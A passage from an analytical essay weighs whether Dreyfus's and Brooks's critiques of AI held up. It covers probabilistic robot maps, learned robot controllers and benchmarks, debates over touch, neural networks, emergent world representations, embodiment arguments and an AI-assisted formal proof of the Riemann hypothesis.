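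Even so, in 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map. This let it clean in straight rows and, after recharging, resume where it had stopped. A robot told to clean the kitchen also needs some representation of the kitchen before it gets there. PackBot, the company's military robot, left most navigation decisions to a soldier with a remote control.

### Maps that allow for error

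The maps that robots use now are different from Shakey's model, which its program treated as simply true. In the approach known as probabilistic robotics, the program records how likely each thing is. Hans Moravec, who had programmed the Stanford Cart, and Alberto Elfes developed an early method of this kind, the occupancy grid, in the mid-1980s. It works like this:

1. Divide the floor into small squares and give each one a probability of being occupied. With no information, this might be 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.
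2. Decide how much a reading should count. Suppose the sonar reports an obstacle 80% of the time when one is there and 20% of the time when none is. Such a report multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4.
3. Update the square after each reading. One report of an obstacle raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a second raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%.
4. If the next pulse bounces away and the sonar reports empty space, divide the odds by 4. The map still gives the wall an 80% chance of being there.

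The robot keeps sensing, as Brooks wanted, but one bad reading no longer removes a wall from its map. The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which isn't always true. If a pulse glances off a wall and misses the sensor, the next pulse from the same spot will probably do the same, so a robot that stands still could gradually erase a real wall.

The robot's position is also uncertain. A common method keeps thousands of guesses about where the robot is, shifts them all as it moves, and discards those that poorly match its sensor readings. Other programs estimate the map and the position together.

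In October 2005 DARPA held a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The year before, no vehicle had travelled eight miles along a similar course. This time five finished, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

Stanley's lasers scanned the ground ahead, and its software mapped the area around the car. The map depended on a precise estimate of the car's tilt. An error of half a degree makes ground 20 meters away seem about 17 centimeters too high, so a flat road appears to have a curb across it. The software marked an obstacle only where such errors were unlikely to explain a difference in height. Stanley's builders tuned this test by having a person drive the car and treating the ground under the wheels as safe. The software also used a camera to find ground of the same color farther ahead, so that the car could slow down in time if the road seemed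 to end.

DARPA's road-following teams had dropped their models in the 1980s, but Stanley's map worked because its software allowed for likely errors in the map. That seems to answer Brooks's warning that models go wrong, though not his point about abstraction. DARPA gave each team the route as a list of closely spaced positions, so Stanley had to stay on the road but did not have to understand much about the desert. The car ran about thirty programs in parallel with no master program, which was close to Brooks's style, but the programs departed from that style by sharing a map.

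### Controllers that learn

Robot builders now train many controllers on examples instead of programming each behavior. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* explains that a VLA combines image recognition, language processing and control of movement. The program converts camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the table", into numbers, which a neural network uses to produce the next movements. Google's early versions divided each kind of movement, such as moving the hand left or right, into 256 steps, and chose a step much as a language model chooses a word. Newer models often produce a short stretch of smooth motion at once. To train one, people typically guide a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and the network learns to imitate them.

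Many of these systems separate slow reasoning from fast control. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that plans a task, estimates progress, and calls on a VLA to move the robot. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 makes the split inside one model, with a vision and language part that runs about 10 times a second and a movement part that runs about 120 times a second. Both designs are fairly close to Gat's layers, except that nobody wrote the behaviors by hand.

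*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA in November 2026. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in sorted containers, with a 96% success rate. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that a reasoning model kept track of the job while the VLA moved the arms and hands. It adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If 96% is the rate for single brackets, a robot would pick ten in a row correctly only about two times in three.

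The laboratory results vary widely. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, a task the earlier model had always failed, but swept trash into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to give checkmate, and loading a dishwasher. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

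OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, at the abacus, and at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models could walk the robot to a goal, but together they got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Brooks had expected reasoning to be the easy part once a robot could move and sense. These models could do arithmetic and write programs before they controlled a robot, and they fail most often at handling ordinary objects.

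Researchers have not settled whether a language model should control a robot's movements directly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that was already trained, which favors keeping the two in separate layers. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a different result with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects when it guided the movements from what the cameras saw, but only 25% of the time on an easier test when it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions. The experiment was small, but its result fits Brooks's warning that a description prepared in advance can leave out what a robot needs.

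The learned models have representations in Newell and Simon's sense, since patterns inside the network depend on particular objects and affect what the robot does to them. Unlike SHRDLU's and Pengi's designers, the models' designers do not choose these patterns one by one. But the reasoning models also make explicit plans, which the robots in Brooks's program were supposed to work without.

### Brooks on touch

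By 2025 Brooks was criticizing a different assumption, that humanoid robots could learn dexterity from videos of people using their hands. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were training robots this way. Brooks argued in his essay on dexterity that this would fail because video leaves out touch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks has a stake in the dispute, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors ask him why he isn't building humanoids.

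A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks cites a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches, and takes four times as long.

Brooks also argued that machine learning has succeeded where engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech programs, for instance, split sound into short frames and frequency bands before learning begins, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep speech understandable. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

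The main evidence against Brooks comes from his colleague Benjie Holson, who had proposed a set of everyday tasks as a test for humanoid robots. The essay cites these tasks as examples of what robots can't do. Holson later told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with vision alone. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and more demonstrations.

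Progress has also been fast since Brooks wrote. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. Its average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after others had failed in 143 valid attempts. Language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot controllers, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), despite Brooks's claim, quoted in the forum discussion *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." Playground's report adds that robots remain slow and that most of the real-robot tasks in its benchmarks are unsolved.

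Some results still fit Brooks's explanation. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model that preceded 2.5, using a five-fingered hand, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. People tend to find a bulb's thread by feel, so the lack of touch is a plausible cause. But the same model did precise insertions 89.6% of the time with simple grippers, so the difficulty may lie in controlling many fingers.

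The match video is open to a similar doubt. The woman did light the match, and she could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand. The video clearly shows that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but it doesn't show that a machine needs human-like touch to do such a task at all. Brooks was probably right that touch is why people are so good with their hands, but too confident that robots could do little without human-like touch.

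### What robot builders accepted

Roboticists adopted Brooks's critique in pieces, because they could easily copy one part of a working robot and leave the rest. A builder could give a robot quick reactions to obstacles without accepting that it should have no central map. Dreyfus and Winograd offered nothing that researchers could try out in this way. Working robots also made the limits of Brooks's approach easier to see. Hartley and Pipitone found that his layers were hard to change, a finding that did not depend on any argument with him about the nature of mind.

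Brooks got plenty of credit and some of his methods became standard, but views about representation changed little. Most builders still wanted robots to use maps and plans, though they changed where they used them and how far they trusted them. Much of that change came from statistics, whose methods for handling error owe little to Brooks.

Brooks has moved some way toward the builders' view. In his 2025 essay he objects to controllers that map sensor readings straight to actions, which is close to how people usually describe his early robots. He suggests that people sometimes follow a plan when they do something dexterous, and that touch adjusts how they carry it out. Gat had reached a similar position in 1998. He wrote that planning is not enough for intelligent behavior but that this doesn't make it unnecessary. He suspected that both sides had argued so fiercely because they hoped to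 find "a single, simple, elegant mechanism" behind intelligence.

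## Whether deep learning proved the critics right

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, has dominated AI since about 2012. Some people think its success vindicates Dreyfus, because computers became good at recognizing faces and translating languages only after researchers stopped writing the rules themselves. Others think it refutes him, because digital computers now do things he said they could not do. Both views have some truth in them, because the critics made at least four different claims:

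- Nobody can capture everyday skill in hand-written rules.
- No digital computer can have such skill.
- Intelligent action does not need internal representations.
- Intelligence needs a body and a stake in the world, so that things can go well or badly for whoever has it.

Dreyfus defended all four claims at one time or another. Winograd and Flores relied mostly on the claim about rules, and Brooks is best known for the one about representations, though he later softened it.

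### How a network holds a skill

Bar-Hillel's example shows how training can replace a written rule. Suppose a program has to decide whether "pen" means a playpen or a writing tool. An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Here p is the probability that the pen is a playpen. The input x₁ is 1 if the word "toy" is nearby, x₂ is 1 if "ink" is nearby, and each is 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every sentence. The right answer y is 1 for a playpen and 0 for a writing pen. After each example, the training program adds (y − p)x₁ to the first weight and (y − p)x₂ to the second.

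1. The first sentence contains "toy", and the answer is a playpen. The weight for "toy" rises to 0.5.
2. The next contains "ink", and the answer is a writing pen. The weight for "ink" falls to −0.5.
3. When another sentence contains "toy", p is already 0.62, and more examples push it toward 1.

Nobody programmed the neuron to associate toys with playpens. But it is still crude. It only checks which words are present, so it can't distinguish between Bar-Hillel's two sentences about a pen and an inkstand and must get one of them wrong.

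Language models avoid this with the transformer, a design that combines many layers of neurons with a mechanism called attention. The network represents each word and its position as a list of numbers. For each word, it scores how much every earlier word matters and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If three words score 2, 0 and 0, for example, the first gets e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 79% of the attention. The network mixes in information from the words in these proportions and repeats the process in every layer. Training the network to predict the next word also sets the weights that produce the scores.

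Transformers get around the regress that worried Dreyfus, in which picking out the relevant facts always takes another rule. Shakeri (2026) grants this in *The Metaphysics We Train*, but thinks that Dreyfus's criticism still applies in a new form. Dreyfus would have found the method odd, because he thought that people go straight to what matters without considering the rest, whereas standard attention scores every earlier word, including the irrelevant ones. In a text of 1,000 words, that means scoring about half a million pairs each time, which is feasible for a computer.

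Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* treats learning from examples as the approach that Dreyfus wanted. To make a machine recognize strawberries, a symbolic programmer would have listed their features, such as red, dimpled and slightly conical. A learning system is instead shown many strawberries until it can recognize one. For vision and language, this is a fair argument that Dreyfus was right. But the success of learning shows only that hand-written rules are unnecessary. Projects such as Cyc, which tried to write the knowledge down and stalled, are more direct evidence that such rules are not enough.

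The claim also doesn't hold for every skill. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using enormous searches and a method of judging positions that its builders had largely written and tuned by hand. Programs that learned to judge positions later became much stronger.

Dreyfus also did not come up with the alternative to logicist AI, so deep learning vindicates the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt more directly than it does Dreyfus. Rosenblatt was training simple neural networks called perceptrons in the late 1950s. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, quotes Rosenblatt's view that it is easier to specify a physical system and study what it does than to specify the behavior and design a system to produce it.

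### The same skill on a digital computer

In the summary of his 1965 report, Dreyfus argued that any attempt to analyze intelligent behavior in a digital computer's language, not only through hand-written rules, leaves out three human abilities: awareness at the fringe of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that two of them, which included chess and ordinary language, would have to wait for a different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the human brain.

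Today's neural networks run on digital chips, which store each weight as a string of bits. If such a network can translate a sentence, so can the digital computer that runs it. A defender of Dreyfus might answer that the network itself is the different sort of computer Dreyfus had in mind, since Rosenblatt modeled his perceptron on the brain. But Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an ordinary IBM computer in 1958, and the Dreyfus brothers acknowledged in 1988 that one could build such a device or simulate it on a digital computer.

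Dreyfus argued in 1965 that people have skills they cannot write down as rules, and that a digital computer therefore could not have them. He was largely right about people but wrong to draw that conclusion about computers. He had overlooked programs whose written rules describe how to adjust numbers rather than how to perform the skill. Papert had made this point in 1968 with his sealed computer.

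Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make nearly the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. They treat Dreyfus as a critic of one way of programming computers, and joke that a book called "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do" might have had less impact. Their reading is more generous to the 1965 report than the report's own summary supports.

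In their 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig listed issues that Dreyfus had raised, including background knowledge, uncertainty, learning and the importance of an agent's situation. They wrote that standard AI designs now incorporated many of these issues, and called this "evidence of AI's progress, not of its impossibility." This is a sound reply to the claim that AI is impossible, but a less convincing one to Dreyfus's diagnosis of AI's problems, because he was presumably right about something if standard designs came to address his concerns. Moreover, no program in 2003 had anything close to a child's common sense.

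Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, gives Dreyfus more credit, saying that researchers arrived at better ideas of intelligence partly by absorbing his criticism. This is true of Winograd and Agre, who both talked with him. Deep learning, whose main ideas came from Rosenblatt and his successors, shows much less sign of his influence.

### The revival of June 2026

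By June 2026 people were again widely sharing Dreyfus's report, along with the story of how MIT researchers had treated him. On Hacker News, one user quoted the textbook's 2003 verdict to show that Dreyfus was out of date. Another user, f_klem, checked the third edition and objected that it cites Reiter's 1991 solution to the frame problem, which solves a different problem from the one Dreyfus raised. This is right, because Reiter solved the logical problem, while Dreyfus had raised the problem of relevance. But f_klem also doubted that modern AI had dealt with the critique at all, which is hard to maintain now that language models usually pick out the relevant facts in a conversation without anyone listing them.

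Stager and Martinez found the story circulating on social media, in faculty meetings, and in newsletters critical of educational technology. They think it appeals to people who are uneasy about AI, because it has a lone prophet whom the experts punished for being right. Papert made a similar complaint in 1968, when he wrote that many people praised Dreyfus's papers "because they like his conclusions."

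Stager and Martinez also revive Papert's distinction between Turing barriers and theory barriers. A Turing barrier is a permanent limit on what any computer can do, such as a problem that no algorithm can solve, while a theory barrier exists only because nobody yet knows how to do something. They argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers. Face recognition, for example, seemed as though it might depend on human intuition, but it became routine once researchers had better mathematics and more data. This fairly explains where his claim about digital computers went wrong. But they also hold that his arguments apply at most to symbolic AI, which overlooks what he wrote about neural networks over the following decades.

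### Dreyfus on networks and robots

The Dreyfus brothers cautiously welcomed neural networks in 1988. They wrote that if networks with several layers succeeded, researchers would have to stop assuming that intelligent behavior requires a theory of the world. A neuron inside a trained network may not respond to any feature a person would recognize, and one more training example can change what it responds to. But they also thought that neural networks might "simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had.

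Their main worry was generalization. Someone asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4 might answer 8, because each number is double the last, or 7, because the gap grows by one each time. A network may likewise generalize from its examples in a way its designer didn't intend. The designer can rule out unwanted patterns in advance, but then the common sense belongs to the designer, and the network can't adapt when a new context calls for a different pattern.

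This was a good prediction of a real kind of failure. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that correctly labeled pictures of horses by detecting a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier scored well, and researchers found the problem only when they examined what the network was using.

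Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus suspected that a network would share people's sense of a reasonable generalization only if it also shared their needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies. Language models instead learn from a vast amount of text written by people with bodies and needs, and this text reflects much of what people find relevant or appropriate. Developers then train the models further on human judgments about which answers are better. This training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the intended pattern, but it works in far more contexts than the brothers expected of a network without a human body.

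In his 2007 paper *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus criticized attempts to build machines based on his ideas. He complained that Brooks's robots responded to fixed features of their surroundings and could not learn that something had become important. In his view, Brooks had avoided the problem of relevance by deciding in advance what was relevant. He made a similar objection to Pengi. Agre and Chapman had defined in advance what counted as "the bee that is chasing me" and what to do about it, so the program acquired no skill by playing.

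Dreyfus preferred the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded activity in the brains of rabbits as they learned to recognize smells. Freeman found that each learned smell had its own pattern of activity across the whole region he recorded, and that learning a new smell altered the patterns for the old ones. The patterns depended on both a smell's chemistry and what it had come to mean for the rabbit. Dreyfus thought this might explain how an animal responds to what matters without consulting a stored description. But he argued that a machine that responded as people do would need a model of a body like ours, with our desires, pains and culture, and he saw little prospect of anyone building one.

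Dreyfus's criticism of Brooks's robots and Pengi seems right, and it matches his complaint about symbolic AI. But his condition for success was too strict, at least for what a machine can do with words. He died in April 2017, two months before researchers at Google introduced the transformer.

### A board that nobody drew

The evidence suggests that language models use internal representations to do all this. If they didn't, they would support the more radical side of Brooks and Dreyfus. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as E3 and D3, with no rules or description of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%.

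To find out how, the researchers trained small separate networks, called probes, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. When the researchers repeated this with an untrained network, the probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the information came from training.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers edited the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different board, for example one with a piece flipped from black to white. If the network was using this board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The method worked even for positions that cannot occur in a real game, which the network could not have memorized.

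This is a representation by Newell and Simon's definition of designation, because the network's behavior depends on the board through that internal state, but no designer chose it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues, found a simpler way to read the state. The network mainly records whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. "Mine" is an indexical description, like Agre and Chapman's "the bee that is chasing me", but the Othello network learned it through training, whereas Agre and Chapman had to write theirs by hand.

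Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, sides with Brooks and argues that language models complete familiar practices without reasoning about things. On this view, a language model that plays chess continues a list of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" and needs no model of the board. The two knight moves in this list are by different pieces, first White's knight and then Black's, but Wallis says they involve the same piece at different times. A model of the board is useful for keeping track of this difference.

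Adam Karvonen tested this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a transformer on the written moves of real games, recovered the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and changed its moves by editing that activity. The network also estimated the players' skill, since weak and strong players make different moves. Raising this estimate increased the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times. Wallis was discussing a different model, but Karvonen's result shows that "representing the board" can be how a network goes about "completing the game", so the two explanations are compatible.

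Results are less clean in domains that are larger and less exact than board games. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The models' directions were almost always valid, but the map they implied contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 67%, although a model with an accurate map could have found detours easily.

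*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports similar evidence from a full-sized language model, a version of Claude. Anthropic's researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity representing Texas as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so much of what happens inside such models remains unexplained.

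Brooks was right that designers do not have to give a robot or a program a description of the world. The stronger claim, that intelligence needs no such descriptions, looks wrong, because networks trained to predict well keep forming them. These descriptions are often partial and suited to one task, as Toto's map was, which is close to what Brooks accepted in 1991.

### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

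Budding uses this kind of evidence to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Tacit knowledge in this sense falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program like Cyc has explicit knowledge of a rule because it stores the rule as a sentence. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behavior happens to fit. For example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean a cat" and "slit pupils mean a cat", and the sorted pictures alone don't show which rule it uses, if either.

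In Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it implements the rule. Its internal states must have a describable meaning and a structure that the process responds to, and the same internal cause must produce all the cases that the rule covers. Davies thought that neural networks with many overlapping representations would fail these conditions, but Budding argues that transformers can meet them.

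The main example is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights to change a single fact. In Budding's illustration, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model then describes walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach it, though nobody edited that answer separately. If one change alters many related answers, those answers probably share an internal cause.

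Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and a study by Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), supports that caution. They found that edits to a fact could work just as well in parts of the network where tracing methods had not located it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the network had stored the fact.

The example also differs from what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, because a language model can state where the Eiffel Tower is. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds a rule, whether or not it can state it. A model's ability to tell which of two jokes is funnier would fit Polanyi's idea better. Still, Davies's conditions are an advance for anyone who thinks tacit knowledge is too vague to study, because researchers can check them by intervening in a network.

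### Bodies and stakes

Language models learn mostly from text, have no bodies, and cannot be hurt. If intelligence needed a body and a stake in the world, they should fail at whatever people learn by living in it. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) predict something like this in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that models make up facts, or "hallucinate", because words in a transformer relate only to other words, while people's understanding also rests on a sense of time, on mood, and on caring how things turn out.

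Their example is a request to explain how learning from Galileo influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A person who knows roughly when the two men lived would reject the question, since Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. A model might produce a fluent essay, because both names often appear near words like "astronomy". They expect similar trouble when a model has to explain why a television won't turn on after someone spills coffee on the remote control.

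Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the best current models are less likely to get the Galileo question wrong, but they attribute this to added filters and say that the underlying network still has no structure for time. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), however, Gurnee and Tegmark found that models had acquired such a structure without a separate filter. They applied simple probes to a model's internal activity as it processed a historical figure's name, and could estimate roughly when that person had died.

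They also argue that a transformer cannot decline to answer, because it always has to produce another word. But those words can decline the question, as in "I don't know" or "Aristotle could not have met Galileo", and training can make such replies more likely. Made-up facts remain a problem, but the claim that better training only masks it is hard to test, because any error counts as support for the theory and any error that disappears is said to be masked. To make the claim testable, they would have to name a mistake that no amount of training can remove.

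Shakeri accepts that the engineering works and asks what a machine is doing when it performs a task, whereas Dreyfus asked whether it could perform the task at all. In Shakeri's view, networks can handle uncertainty but not ambiguity. A model can represent 60% confidence in one reading of a situation and 40% in another. But someone deciding whether to report a friend's fraud has to commit to a course of action and live with it, however accurate the probabilities are. A model has nothing to lose, so it cannot recognize that some choices call for commitment, and it cannot question its training objective.

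Part of Shakeri's case rests on how attention is calculated. The shares of attention given to different words must add up to 1, so giving one word more leaves less for the others. Shakeri compares this to a public life in which everything has to compete on one scale, but means the comparison as an interpretation, not a literal identity. The comparison is a weak guide to what a whole model can do, because attention shares determine how information moves between words in one step of a long calculation. A model built from such steps can still write that two values are not comparable, just as a computer built from on-off switches can print the word "maybe".

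Models do object to requests, question a user's goals, and say that a dilemma has no right answer. Shakeri could reply that training produced these responses too, and that nothing is at stake for the model when it gives them. That may be true, but the claim is then no longer about what models can do, and no improvement in their behavior could count against it. Winograd and Flores's argument from commitment had the same limitation. Both arguments are best read as claims about responsibility and about how people should regard these machines. Shakeri recommends seeing AI as equipment, like Heidegger's hammer, rather than as a defective person.

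Wallis's version is easier to test. It draws on Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who thought that children learn to reason with symbols by interacting with adults. A small child says something that sounds like "duck", her grandfather takes her to the pond, and she learns only later that the word refers to the birds. Wallis thinks that language models are still at that early stage and have to learn symbolic thinking through interaction. An advanced mathematical proof is a good place to look for the ability Wallis thinks they lack.

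Bodies may still matter for some abilities. Robots remain clumsy with ordinary objects, though they are improving quickly. But the claim that a machine needs a body to perform well has mostly proved wrong for tasks that people can do through text.

### Judgment and logic in one proof

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the points where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August, Claude had raised the share of these points proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said then that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

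The proof that followed in November was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI had already announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had put its results fully into Lean.

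Lean's checker does almost exactly what McCarthy and Hayes imagined in 1969 for their "Missouri program", which would check proofs but not look for them. Finding a long proof is much harder because there are too many paths to try them all. Claude had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing, using learned weights rather than hand-written rules. Bobrow and Stefik were right to object in 1987 that deduction can check a line of reasoning but cannot choose one, and a learned network can now make that choice.

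Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, connect this division of labor to an old dispute between Polanyi and Simon over the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. Polanyi answered that a good researcher has a tacit sense of what the solution will be like. Simon thought that nothing tacit was necessary, only a test for recognizing a solution and a way to generate candidates using rules of thumb that people can state.

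Lean supplies Simon's test, but the sense of which candidates look promising is now in a neural network's weights, where nobody can read it as a list of rules. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test "has moved the tacit component, not removed it." They are promoting their own computer memory system, but this point does not depend on it.

The proof counts heavily against the claim that digital computers lack the judgment for hard intellectual work. It also answers Wallis, at least for mathematics, since a proof like this requires reasoning about what the symbols stand for. But it does little to vindicate the early optimists. In 1960, Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, said that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus mocked this prediction in 1965. The Riemann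 hypothesis is such a theorem, but its proof came 63 years after Gelernter's deadline and depended on a kind of learning that his program did not have.

The proof also doesn't show that logic can handle common sense. In mathematics, people have agreed on the axioms, and Lean can check whether an argument is correct. No such checker exists for whether a remark was tactless, or for which object broke, the bottle or the table. Language models often answer such questions well, but they rely on learned judgment alone.

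Polanyi's idea has also come up in discussions of AI-generated proofs. According to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that problems solved by AI lead to fewer seminars and collaborations, because the people who prompted the solution often cannot answer questions about it. They also quote Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics: "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem." A proof can be fully explicit and still leave mathematicians without the skill to use its ideas elsewhere. At one line per second, reading the first version of the Riemann proof would take 197 days without a break. A version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has 76,000 lines and would take 21 hours.

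## Separating sound diagnoses from failed predictions

People who ask whether Dreyfus or Brooks was "vindicated" usually grade a whole book or career at once. It is more useful to grade one claim at a time. Most of what an informal critique says about machines falls into five kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence. The pages on machine translation in Dreyfus's 1965 report contain all five:

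- **Observation:** Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years, and had mainly learned how complicated language is. Anyone could check this at the time.
- **Diagnosis:** Readers settle ambiguities by drawing on the situation and the speaker's goals, and nobody can turn this ability into strict rules. A diagnosis names a cause, so we can test it by seeing whether programs improve when someone removes that cause.
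- **Scope:** The difficulty affects all digital computers, whatever program they run. One counterexample is enough to refute this. Until one turns up, a reader can ask whether the argument really covers every case it is supposed to cover.
- **Prediction:** Further progress in translation will have to wait for a breakthrough in pattern recognition. Dreyfus gave no date, so this could fail only if translation improved first.
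- **Advice:** Build mechanical dictionaries to help human translators. The fair comparison is with whatever else researchers could have done with the money.

Readers go wrong when they judge one kind of claim by the success or failure of another. Dreyfus correctly observed that research had stalled, which made his claim about all digital computers look better supported than it was. Many people later made the opposite mistake and dismissed his diagnosis because a computer had beaten him at chess.

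Moral objections such as Weizenbaum's don't belong on the list, because no program's performance can settle them.

### Dreyfus's table after sixty years

Near the end of the report, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas in a table. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as the game of nim. He thought complex formal activities, such as chess, were open to computers "to only a small extent", and he called non-formal ones, such as using ordinary language, "totally intractable". He gave no dates, but he named the procedure he thought each activity required, so we can compare those procedures with the methods that eventually worked.

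The table below covers eight activities from the two areas he doubted. He gave no particular test for most of his entries, so the dates depend partly on which achievement one counts. By "global intuition" he meant sensing which part of a position is promising before counting out moves there.

| Activity | What Dreyfus thought it required | When digital computers managed it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
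| Riddles | A perceptive guess | 2011 for the clues on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; 2020s more generally | Text search with learned scoring, then language models |
| Loosely defined problems | Insight into what matters | 2020s, for many problems that people can put into words | Language models |
| Translation | Understanding words in their context of use | Early 2010s for a rough understanding; 2020s for good quality in major languages | Statistics from translated texts, then neural networks |
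| Varied and distorted patterns | Comparison with a typical case | 1990s for handwritten digits; about 2015 for objects in photographs | Neural networks |
| Chess | Global intuition and counting out moves | 1997 | Enormous search with mostly handwritten judgments of positions |
| Go | Global intuition and counting out moves | 2016 | Neural networks that guide a search |
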